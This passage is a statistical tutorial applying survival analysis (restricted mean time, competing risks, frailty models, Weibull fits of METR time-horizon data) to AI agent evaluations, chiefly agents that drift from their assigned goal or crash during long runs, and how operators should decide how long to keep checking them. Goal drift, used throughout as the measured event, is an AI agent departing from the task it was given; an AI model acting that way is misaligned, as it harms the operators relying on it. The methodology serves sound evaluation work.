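### Means and medians that the data cannot supply

Three of the 20 invented runs were still event-free at step 50, and in the Kaplan-Meier estimate they represent 22.5% of all runs. The mean event-free time depends on how much longer these runs would have stayed event-free. If they would have lasted another 10 steps on average, the mean is 26 steps, but if they would have lasted another 1,000, it is 249. *Estimation of Heterogeneous Restricted Mean Survival Time Using Random Forest* states the problem generally by splitting the mean at the latest possible censoring time. Only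 the part before that time can be estimated from the data.

The mean time to drift is even harder to define, because a run that breaks down before drifting has no drift time, and a longer step budget would not give it one. The eight runs that did drift took 19.4 steps on average, but that figure describes only runs that drifted within 50 steps.

The median has the same weakness. Among the eight drifted runs it is 17.5 steps, halfway between the fourth drift (step 10) and the fifth (step 25). The cumulative incidence of drift never reaches one half (it is 42.5% at step 50), so 17.5 steps is not the time by which the agent has usually drifted. The median also changes with the budget. If the same runs had stopped at step 30, it would have been 10.

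Some agents have no median time to drift, however long the budget. For example, an agent with a 1% hazard of drift and a 5% hazard of breakdown at every step eventually drifts in only one run in six, because the other five break down first.

An evaluator can report an unreached median as "not reached by step 50" and add a lower quantile that was reached. In the invented data, for example, a quarter of runs have drifted by step 25. Li and colleagues mark unreached medians with a plus sign, which is good practice, but their low-risk groups have medians of "7.8+", "7.9+" and "8.0+" in conversations limited to eight turns. If more than half of the conversations outlast the limit, we know only that the median is above 8.

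### The area under the curve

The restricted mean avoids these problems by counting time only up to a fixed horizon, $\tau$. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define it as the mean of $\min(T, \tau)$, which equals the area under the survival curve from zero to $\tau$. For deaths, it is the life expectancy over the first $\tau$ years. When time comes in whole steps, the area is a sum:

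$$E[\min(T,\tau)] = \sum_{j=0}^{\tau-1} S(j).$$

The sum works because a run adds 1 for every $j$ it outlasts. A run with an event at step 10 outlasts $j = 0, 1, \dots, 9$, so it adds 10 steps, including the step of the event.

Suppose that we treat breakdowns as censoring. The curve for drift alone then stands at 1 until step 10, at 0.75 until step 25, at 0.5 until step 40 and at 0.375 until step 50, so the restricted mean is

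$$10(1) + 15(0.75) + 15(0.5) + 10(0.375) = 32.5 \text{ steps}.$$

The restricted mean time to drift is the average drift-free time, out of 50 steps, of a hypothetical agent that never breaks down. The estimate is correct only if breakdown is independent of drift, which the data can't confirm. Without that assumption, the mean could be anywhere from 24.0 to 37.5 steps, according to Peterson's bounds.

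### Dividing the 50 steps by cause

A second version describes the agent with its breakdowns included. Per Kragh Andersen showed in *Decomposition of number of life years lost according to causes of death* (2013) that the area under the cumulative incidence curve for one cause, up to the horizon, is the expected time lost to that cause before the horizon. At every step, a run is event-free, drifted or broken down, so the three probabilities add up to 1 and the areas under their curves add up to the horizon.

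| Completed steps | Number of steps | Event-free | Drifted | Broken down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–9 | 5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10–19 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20–24 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 25–39 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 40–49 | 10 | 0.225 | 0.425 | 0.35 |
| Area | 50 | 24.0 | 12.5 | 13.5 |

Each area is the sum of a column's probabilities multiplied by the number of steps for which they hold:

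$$\text{event-free: } 5(1) + 5(0.8) + 10(0.6) + 5(0.45) + 15(0.3) + 10(0.225) = 24.0$$

$$\text{lost to drift: } 15(0.2) + 15(0.35) + 10(0.425) = 12.5$$

$$\text{lost to breakdown: } 15(0.2) + 30(0.35) = 13.5$$

The average run therefore has 24 event-free steps out of 50. None of the three figures requires an assumption about what the broken-down runs would otherwise have done, but all three are imprecise. The 12.5 steps have a standard error of 3.7 and a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 20, based on the variance formula in *Restricted mean time lost for survival and competing risks data* (Scheike and Holst, 2026), adjusted for tied events.

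The word "lost" comes from the study of mortality and can mislead here, because an agent may keep acting after it drifts. An agent that drifts at step 10 may spend the next 40 steps buying the wrong stocks. Even if it returns to its goal at step 15, the calculation counts all 40 steps as lost, because it uses only the first drift. Estimating the time actually spent off the goal requires a multi-state model.

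The time lost to breakdown also differs from the time a developer would gain by fixing the crashes. If breakdown is independent of drift, the fix would recover 8.5 of the 13.5 steps lost to breakdown, raising the average event-free time from 24.0 to 32.5 steps. The other 5 steps would be lost to drift instead. Preventing all drift while the crashes continued would raise the average to 35.0, a gain of 11. The two gains add up to 19.5 steps, fewer than the 26 the agent loses in total.

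Andersen, Canudas-Romo and Keiding (2013), in *Cause-specific measures of life years lost*, find the same gap in mortality data. Danish men in 2005 lost 10.5 years of life before age 85, but the gains from eliminating each of four groups of causes in turn add up to only 8.7 years. Andersen et al. prefer the additive measure, partly because it describes a world where all the causes operate.

When Andersen and colleagues compared Denmark with Russia, they found that Russian men lived about 16 fewer years before age 85 than Danish men, yet lost less time to cancer (1.4 years against 2.0). They suggest that other causes may have killed the Russian men first. Early crashes can similarly reduce the time an agent loses to drift, so ranking agents by that measure can be misleading.

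The division also depends on coding each run's ending correctly. If one of the four crashes at step 5 was really a drift, 2.25 steps move from the crash column to the drift column, because that run has a weight of 1/20 over the remaining 45 steps.

### Comparing two conditions in steps

In the reminder example from the hazard regressions, ten of the 20 runs had the goal repeated at every step. Over 50 steps, time is split very differently in these runs than in the other ten.

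| Average steps out of 50 | No reminders | Reminders | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-free | 28.7 | 19.5 | −9.2 (−24 to 5) |
| Lost to drift | 18.3 | 6.5 | −11.8 (−25 to 2) |
| Lost to breakdown | 3.0 | 24.0 | +21.0 (7 to 35) |

With reminders, the average run loses about 12 fewer steps to drift but 21 more to breakdown, so it has nine fewer event-free steps. Adding the differences in steps gives the overall effect, which can't be worked out from the regressions' odds ratios alone (0.54 for drift and 11.5 for breakdown).

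Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of lost step is. A drifted agent may be doing damage, while a crashed one does nothing. If a step after drift is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a step after breakdown, these estimates favor reminders. Andersen and colleagues note that studies of disease burden commonly weight lost years in a similar way.

Dividing the time lost by cause can show where two groups differ. Scheike and Holst analyse bone marrow transplants, after which a patient can die from the treatment or relapse. Among patients whose transplants had not been depleted of T cells, those with low platelet counts lost 40% of the time before the horizon to treatment-related death, compared with 23% for those with high counts. Both groups lost 14% to relapse, so the difference between them was almost entirely in treatment-related death. Scheike and Holst also provide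 regressions with time lost as the outcome, so an analyst can adjust for task or model and still report the result in steps.

### What hazard ratios do better and worse

The restricted mean doesn't require proportional hazards. The difference in restricted means is the area between the two survival curves, whether or not the effect changes during a run.

The restricted mean also shows the absolute size of an effect. If nothing else ends the runs, halving a drift hazard of 4% per step adds an average of 10 drift-free steps over the first 50. Halving a hazard of 0.1% gives the same hazard ratio but adds only 0.6 steps. Royston and Parmar give an example from two cancer trials with hazard ratios of 1.16 and 0.85, which are about equally far from 1 on a logarithmic scale. Over five years, average survival differed by about one month in the first trial and three and a half months in the second,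 because far fewer patients died in the first.

A test of restricted means has somewhat less statistical power than the log-rank test when the hazards are proportional. In one of Royston and Parmar's designs, a kidney cancer trial, it needed about 8% more patients. In versions where the treatment effect faded over time, the log-rank test needed 27% to 42% more patients than the test of restricted means. Fading effects may be common in agent runs if the influence of an opening instruction fades.

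Like the cumulative incidence, the time lost to drift depends on both the risk of drift and the risk of breakdown, so a developer studying a working agent still needs the hazard ratio. It is also hard to tell from a single restricted mean when runs drift. A loss of 12.5 steps out of 50 could mean that a quarter of runs drift almost immediately, or that every run drifts about three-quarters of the way through.

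### Choosing the horizon

A restricted mean can't be interpreted without its horizon, and the choice of horizon can decide which agent looks better. Suppose that 30% of agent A's runs drift at step 5, 60% of agent B's runs drift at step 30, and the remaining runs never drift or break down. Agent B then has the longer restricted mean time to drift at any horizon between 5 and 55 steps, and agent A has the longer one beyond that.

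| Horizon | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 36.5 | 38.0 |
| 100 steps | 71.5 | 58.0 |

B is slightly ahead over 50 steps and far behind over 100. Both horizons are valid, and the choice depends on how many steps the agent will work unsupervised, which the operator knows before any run begins.

An evaluator who picks the horizon after seeing the curves can choose one that favors a particular agent. Royston and Parmar expect that analysts may be tempted to choose the horizon that gives the "most significant" result, so they want the main analysis to use one fixed in advance. They suggest that a secondary analysis could search a range of horizons and correct for the search by repeatedly shuffling the treatment labels. Evaluators can also safely plot the difference in restricted mean against every possible horizon, as long as the main result uses the horizon chosen beforehand.

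The horizon must also lie within the period when runs in every group were under observation. If one model had a budget of 50 steps and another had 100, the comparison has to stop at 50. A horizon within this period may still be too long if few runs remain under observation near its end. In the reminders example, only one run with reminders was still under observation after step 30, so a horizon of 30 would be safer than 50. At 30, the mean is 22.0 event-free steps without reminders and 15.5 with them, a difference in the same direction as at 50.

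Changing the horizon at this stage can be legitimate. Royston and Parmar allow the final horizon to depend on how precisely a difference can be estimated, but not on the difference itself. An evaluator could do this by basing the horizon on the number of runs at risk, before anyone looks at which runs drifted.

The bootstrap is usually the simplest way to get an interval for a difference. It draws tasks with replacement, takes all the runs of each drawn task under both conditions, and recalculates the curves and areas. This is repeated a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* resamples whole trials in the same way for its restricted means. The intervals in the reminders table come from a simpler method that treats every run as independent.

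The bootstrap also shows when the horizon is too long. If we resampled the ten runs with reminders, about 24% of the samples would omit the only run that reached step 50 but include the run that the token cap stopped at step 30. Those samples have no curve after step 30, and a program that silently extends the curve or drops the sample will give a misleading interval.

### A published mean and median that seem impossible

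Bogdanov and colleagues report a restricted mean of 16.47 steps for their marshmallow experiments, with a stated horizon of 20 steps. They also report that 82.45% of agents never took the early reward. Over 20 steps, those agents alone would contribute $0.8245 \times 20 = 16.49$ steps to the mean, which is more than the reported 16.47.

The restricted mean probably uses a horizon of 19 steps, since the appendix numbers the steps from 0 to 19 and records agents that waited to the end at step 19. With that horizon, the waiting agents contribute 15.67 steps to the mean, which leaves 0.81 for the others, or an average of 4.6 steps for each agent that claimed. That is plausible, since about a third of the claims came at the first decision. The companion study has the same pattern and does state a horizon of 19. Its restricted mean is 14.8, and the 75.9% of its agents that waited would contribute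 14.4 steps over a horizon of 19 but 15.2 over 20, which is more than the whole mean.

Averaging across cells (combinations of model and experimental condition) can't explain the mismatch, although the appendix labels some of its results as such averages. In each cell, the restricted mean over 20 steps must be at least 20 times the share of agents that waited, so the average restricted mean must also be at least 20 times the average share. The 16.47 is therefore probably correct but reported with the wrong horizon, and is best read as 16.47 steps out of 19.

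The median of about 17 steps, like the companion study's median of 14.8, can't be the median for all agents, because most had no event. Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as the median among the agents that claimed, but that doesn't fit those agents' average of 4.6 steps. If half of them had lasted 17 steps or more, the average would be at least 8.5.

The exact figure, 16.9785, is more likely an average of medians, because a single median of whole-numbered steps would be a whole number or end in .5. Multiplying it by the 512 cells gives a whole number, 8,693, to within rounding, as an average of 512 whole numbers would, though a match this close would happen by chance about one time in 20. In most cells, the majority of agents probably never claimed, which would leave those cells without a median. Someone may have entered the last step instead, but Bogdanov and colleagues don't explain how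 they handled such cells.

If this guess is right, the figure mostly reflects how many cells had a majority of early claims and is a poor measure of when agents claim. The reported medians, 16.97 for agents that could see others' choices and 16.99 for isolated agents, would then be no evidence that the two groups claim at similar times.

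## Why a falling drift rate may reflect a mix of tasks

The hazard of drift in a group of runs can fall over time even when no run in the group becomes safer. An operator who sees it fall may therefore be wrong to conclude that an agent which has kept to its goal for 20 steps has settled down and needs less checking.

Suppose an agent works on equal numbers of hard and easy tasks. At each step, it has a 10% chance of drifting on a hard task and a 1% chance on an easy one, and only drift ends its runs.

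| Step | Hard-task runs still on goal | Easy-task runs still on goal | Hard tasks' share of the risk set | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 11 | 35% | 90% | 28% | 3.5% |
| 21 | 12% | 82% | 13% | 2.2% |
| 51 | 0.5% | 61% | 1% | 1.1% |

The pooled hazard is an average over the runs in the risk set. Runs on hard tasks leave that set sooner, so the average moves towards 1%. The 2.2% hazard at step 21 predicts what share of the remaining runs will drift next, as long as the mix of tasks stays the same. But it is wrong for each individual run, whose hazard is either 10% or 1%. If the operator stops checking at step 20, the surviving runs on hard tasks continue unsupervised, and they are as likely to drift at each step as they were at the start.

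The pooled hazard can fall even while the hazard in every run rises. If both hazards grew by 2% of their value at each step, they would be about 50% higher by step 21, but the pooled hazard would still fall from 5.5% to 2.7%.

### Frailty

Demographers call such a hidden difference in risk frailty. The term comes from Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, who found that life tables which ignore frailty underestimate how fast individuals age. In the usual model, the hazard for task $i$ is a common hazard multiplied by the task's frailty $z_i$:

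$$h_i(t) = z_i\,h_0(t).$$

If the common hazard is a constant $\lambda$ and the frailties follow a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$, the pooled hazard in continuous time is

$$\bar h(t) = \frac{\lambda}{1 + \sigma^2 \lambda t}.$$

It falls whenever the tasks differ at all, and it falls faster the more they differ.

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1983) gives examples of how mixed populations can mislead people. Released prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out, but this could happen even with a constant hazard in each group if some had reformed and others had not. A batch of machines may break down often at first, then rarely, then often again. The early breakdowns could all come from a few badly made machines, while the others only wear out. The same effect may partly explain the early spike in claims that Bogdanov and colleagues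 found in some of their marshmallow experiments, because agents playing a child claim much more often than the rest and so leave the risk set first.

Frailty can also make the effect of a prompt appear to fade. Suppose a new prompt doubles the hazard on every task in the table, to 20% and 2%, for the whole run. At step 1, the pooled hazard is twice what it was under the old prompt. At step 21, it is 2.3% under the new prompt and 2.2% under the old one, because nearly all the hard-task runs have already drifted under the new prompt. An analyst who tested whether the hazard ratio changed over time would find that it did, and might wrongly conclude that the agent had got used to the prompt.

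Crashes can also change the mix of tasks among the runs still going. If half the tasks have a constant 4% hazard of drift per step and the other half 1%, the pooled hazard falls from 2.5% at step 1 to 2.1% at step 21. If the agent also crashes on 10% of steps in the first group and 1% in the second, the pooled hazard falls to 1.2% by step 21.

### Half-lives and declining hazards

The main dispute about whether hazards fall as an agent works concerns task failure, not drift, and time is measured by how long a task takes a human. The data come from METR, a research organisation that tests agents on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software. For each agent, METR fits a curve of success against task length and reports the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

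With the constant hazard that Ord proposed in 2025, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, or half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The formula puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR's estimates were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this within the margin of error.

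Human success fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. People solved about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour ones, while a constant hazard would give 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's text gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, but he noted that a mixture of people with different constant hazards could also produce a slow decline.

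Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{\kappa}{s}\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{\kappa-1}.$$

The scale $s$ stretches the curve. The hazard falls with $t$ if the shape $\kappa$ is below 1, stays constant at 1 and rises above 1. Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their shapes were no closer to the human one. The shape matters most for tasks far from the horizon, as success rates for a one-hour horizon show:

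| Task length | Shape 1 (constant hazard) | Shape 0.6 | Shape 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that hazards probably decline. He based this on every model having a shape parameter significantly below 1. He did not rely on the fit, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. His evidence is weaker than it seems, because the models attempted largely the same tasks. If those tasks differ in difficulty for reasons other than length, that mix will flatten every model's curve.

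Hamilton is more cautious. He warns that task length and difficulty are nearly inseparable in METR's data, and the Weibull curve fitted better than METR's own for only seven of 14 models. METR uses a log-logistic curve,

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. If the slope $\beta$ is above 1, the hazard of this curve rises at first and falls later. Zhao estimates slopes above 1 for 15 of 32 models in METR's older data. So even the direction of the pooled hazard on short tasks can depend on which of two similarly good curves an analyst chooses.

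### What one curve cannot separate

Zhao's main argument is that no curve of success against task length, however precisely measured, can show that hazards fall within tasks. In his model, a task of length $t$ and frailty $Z$ has the success probability

$$p = e^{-Z\,(t/s)^k}.$$

Here $k$ is the shape within a task, and Hamilton's $\kappa$ is the shape of the pooled curve. Zhao proves that a pooled Weibull curve with shape $\kappa$ can come from any $k$ of at least $\kappa$, given a suitable distribution of frailties. Hamilton's lowest value for a leading model, 0.6, is therefore compatible with a within-task hazard that falls ($0.6 \le k < 1$), stays constant ($k = 1$) or rises ($k > 1$). In one of Zhao's simulations, the hazard was constant within every task, but the pooled data gave a fitted shape of 0.53.

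The same holds for METR's log-logistic curve, which can come from any $k \ge \beta$. For example, with a frailty variance of 1 and a constant hazard within each task, the gamma formula gives a pooled survival of $1/(1+\lambda t)$, which is exactly a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1.

The problem resembles the one Tsiatis found for competing risks, where many statistical models fit the same data exactly. But here an evaluator can get more informative data by running each task again.

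### What a second run adds

Suppose that the runs of a task are independent once we know how hard the task is. Two runs then both succeed with probability $p^2$, which doubles the exponent:

$$p^2 = e^{-2Z\,(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z\,(2^{1/k}t/s)^k}.$$

This is the chance that one run would succeed on a task with the same frailty that was $2^{1/k}$ times as long. Averaging over tasks gives

$$P(\text{both runs succeed at length } t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t).$$

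If task length is on a $\log_2$ scale, the curve for succeeding twice is the curve for succeeding once shifted left by $1/k$. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, so the shift is 1. A shift above 1 means the hazard falls within tasks, and a shift below 1 means it rises.

For example, take a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 and tasks at the agent's 50% horizon.

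| Shape within a task | Hazard within a task | One run succeeds | Both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | Constant | 50% | 36% |
| 2 | Rises | 50% | 43% |

Closer agreement between runs points to a rising hazard because it shows that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. These differences flatten the pooled curve, so the curves for individual tasks must be steeper. If the agent either always or never solved each task, both runs would succeed 50% of the time and the shift would be zero.

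Real tasks differ a great deal in difficulty. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) analyses data in which two models each attempted 500 tasks ten times. One model had both a success and a failure on only 41% of the tasks, and the other on only 35%. If a model had a 50% chance of success on every task, we would expect it to have both on 99.8% of them. Even with a 10% chance on every task, we would expect both on 65%.

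They also show how much these differences can contribute to a pooled figure. In one of their examples, an agent solves one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that scores each run only by its task's failure rate ranks a random failed run above a random successful one 90% of the time (counting ties as half), but it does no better than chance among runs of the same task. Monitors that read the first part of each run also did little better than chance within a task, scoring 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

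### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the shift to two public releases of METR's data, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. Runs launched together may share a fault in the infrastructure, which would make them agree for reasons unrelated to the task and push the estimated shift down. The safest estimates therefore pair runs that started at different times. For models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, these estimates of the shift (with 95% intervals) are:

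| Model | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20–0.76) | – |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17–0.76) | 0.46 (0.21–0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12–0.54) | 0.45 (0.23–0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16–0.79) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03–0.61) | – |
| Claude 4 Opus | – | 0.67 (0.37–1.19) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.52 (0.27–0.97) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.57 (0.28–1.05) |

A dash means Zhao gives no such estimate. An interval below 1 suggests a rising hazard. All five intervals for the older release lie below 1, as do three of the five for the newer one. No interval for any model in his main analyses lies entirely above 1, so he finds no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. He points out that this does not prove there is no fall.

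The results are less stable in the newer release. When Zhao uses all pairs of runs, nine of ten intervals lie below 1. When he keeps only the tasks for which people were actually timed, none of the ten does, and with only the estimated times, none of six does. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also change. The median shift across all eligible models is 0.66 with every task, 0.78 with timed tasks and 0.98 with estimated ones, although the last figure covers fewer models. Zhao suggests errors in the human times or a changing mix of tasks as possible causes. If the mix is the cause, his method corrects for one kind of pooling but is still affected by another.

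Several assumptions could overturn the finding of a rising hazard. The distribution of difficulty must be the same at every task length, apart from the effect of length itself. If short tasks come mostly from one source and long ones from another, the estimate can be wrong in either direction: in Zhao's examples, a true shift of 0.5 appears as 0.32 or 0.70. Repeating hard tasks more often than easy ones can also bias it, as can any correlation that persists between runs started at different times. To bring the estimates up to 1 without any real change in the hazard, that correlation would have to be between 0.26 and 0.77, depending on the model and release. (Random errors in the human times would probably have the opposite effect and hide a rising hazard.)

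The hardest assumption to defend is that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour, because METR never observes the same task at two lengths. Without this assumption, a shift below 1 shows only that tasks get harder for the agent faster than they get longer for a human, and we can't use it to infer anything about the second hour of a run.

The negative result depends on much less. A fitted shape below 1 is not evidence that agents become more reliable as they work, whatever the repeated runs show. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, but the algebra of the shift takes one line and the gamma example is easy to check.

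### Evidence counted in steps

*How Fast Do Agents Rot* (Mittal, 2026) uses a time scale closer to that of a drift study and reaches the opposite conclusion to Hamilton's. Mittal ran nine models, none of them recent, on four kinds of synthetic task with 2 to 32 dependent steps. The 10,664 runs again measure task failure, not drift. Mittal reports that success follows a constant-hazard curve in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but also that the hazard accelerates within a run. The comparison included only two other curves, a straight line and a sudden threshold, so it could not detect a gradual change.

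The claim of acceleration rests on average accuracy per step, which falls from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This average appears to include runs that have already made an error, whereas a hazard excludes them. If it does, and if agents rarely recover, as Mittal says, accuracy must fall whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant. With a constant hazard of 3% per step and no recovery, accuracy would average 85% over the first ten of 30 steps and 46% over the last ten.

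If errors are almost permanent, the figures suggest a falling hazard. If the hazard were constant and the same for every run, an average of 58% in the first third would fall to less than 10% in the last. The observed average in the last third is 44%, probably because the data pool weak models, which fail immediately, with strong ones that hardly fail at all.

The paper's projections also seem to result from pooling. Mittal gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and predicts 42% success over eight steps, but $0.61^8$ is only 2%. Predicted success then falls from 30% at 30 steps to 24% at 100, which implies a hazard of just 0.3% per step. Averaging a separate constant-hazard projection for each model and task would produce this pattern, because the most reliable combinations account for most of the predicted success in long runs.

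A task in which the agent follows a hidden chain of links by calling a tool provides better support for acceleration. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with eight links and 13% with 16. If the longer runs failed at the same rate as the shorter ones over their first eight links, the model's hazard rose from about 2% per link over those links to about 21% over the next eight. DeepSeek-V3's hazard rose less. This compares one model on one kind of task at several lengths, as Zhao recommends, but judging by the percentages, each model had only about 15 runs at each length, and some weaker models did better with 16 links than with eight.

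The timing of errors in failed runs doesn't show whether the hazard falls during a run either. In their study of command-line agents, Zhao and colleagues dated the decisive error in each of 1,184 failed runs. The median was step 7, although the failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. This early median isn't enough to show a falling hazard, because a constant hazard with the same median would put the mean at about step 10, not far from the observed 11.9. The slightly longer tail could come from mixing 89 tasks and 21 systems, or from a change in the hazard during the run. With only one run for each combination of task and system, the data can't distinguish these explanations.

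### Designing a drift study that can tell the difference

Unlike METR's data, which show only whether a run succeeded, a drift study records the step at which each run drifts. If it runs each task more than once, it can compare early and late steps of the same task directly.

Even two runs per task can help show whether a falling drift rate reflects a mix of tasks. In the example with hazards of 10% and 1%, 53% of all runs drift within 20 steps. If the first run of a task drifts in that time, the second has a 76% probability of doing so. If the first doesn't, the probability is 27%. If all tasks were instead alike and the hazard within each fell from 5.5% to 2.2%, the pooled curve would be the same, but the second run would have a 53% probability of drifting whatever the first one did. About 40 tasks with two runs each would usually be enough to tell these two cases apart. New tasks improve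 the precision of an average more than repeat runs do, so a sensible compromise is to use many tasks and run each two or three times.

The analysis must then take account of the task. Clustered standard errors don't do this, since they widen the interval around a falling hazard without changing the fall. An analyst can add a frailty term to the logistic regression for run $i$ of task $j$:

$$\log\frac{h_{ij}(t)}{1-h_{ij}(t)} = \alpha_t + \beta x_{ij} + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

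The step terms $\alpha_t$ now describe how the hazard changes within a task. If each task is run several times, we can estimate $\sigma$ from how closely runs of the same task agree. With only one run per task, we have to infer $\sigma$ from the shape of the pooled curve, and the estimate depends on the assumed distribution of $u_j$.

Stratification estimates a separate curve for each task or group of similar tasks, which avoids assuming a distribution. It needs several drifts in each group. Giving every task its own coefficient is unsafe when each task has only one run. A drift always falls on the last row of its run, so the regression would estimate a steeply rising hazard from any data.

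Runs of the same task can also differ from the start, for example because the agent happened to write a better plan at step 1, so repeating one task can still produce a mix of runs. To test whether runs with the same plan have similar drift times, an evaluator could copy a run just after the agent writes the plan and continue each copy separately.

Running the same task at several lengths also tests whether the length of an assignment affects the agent. An evaluator might give an agent the first 10, 20 and 40 parts of one assignment, with several runs of each. If the hazard over the first ten parts is the same in all three versions, the long version behaves like a continuation of the short one. If it differs, length does affect the agent, and a curve pieced together from short and long tasks would be misleading. A study that records only whether the agent had drifted by the end depends entirely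 on this check.

Until a study has done some of this work, it can report that surviving runs drift less often, but not that individual agents become less likely to drift as they run. An operator needs to know whether the hazard falls over time for the kind of task the agent will do. In the two-task example, it doesn't fall for either kind, so the hard tasks need as much checking at step 40 as at step 1.
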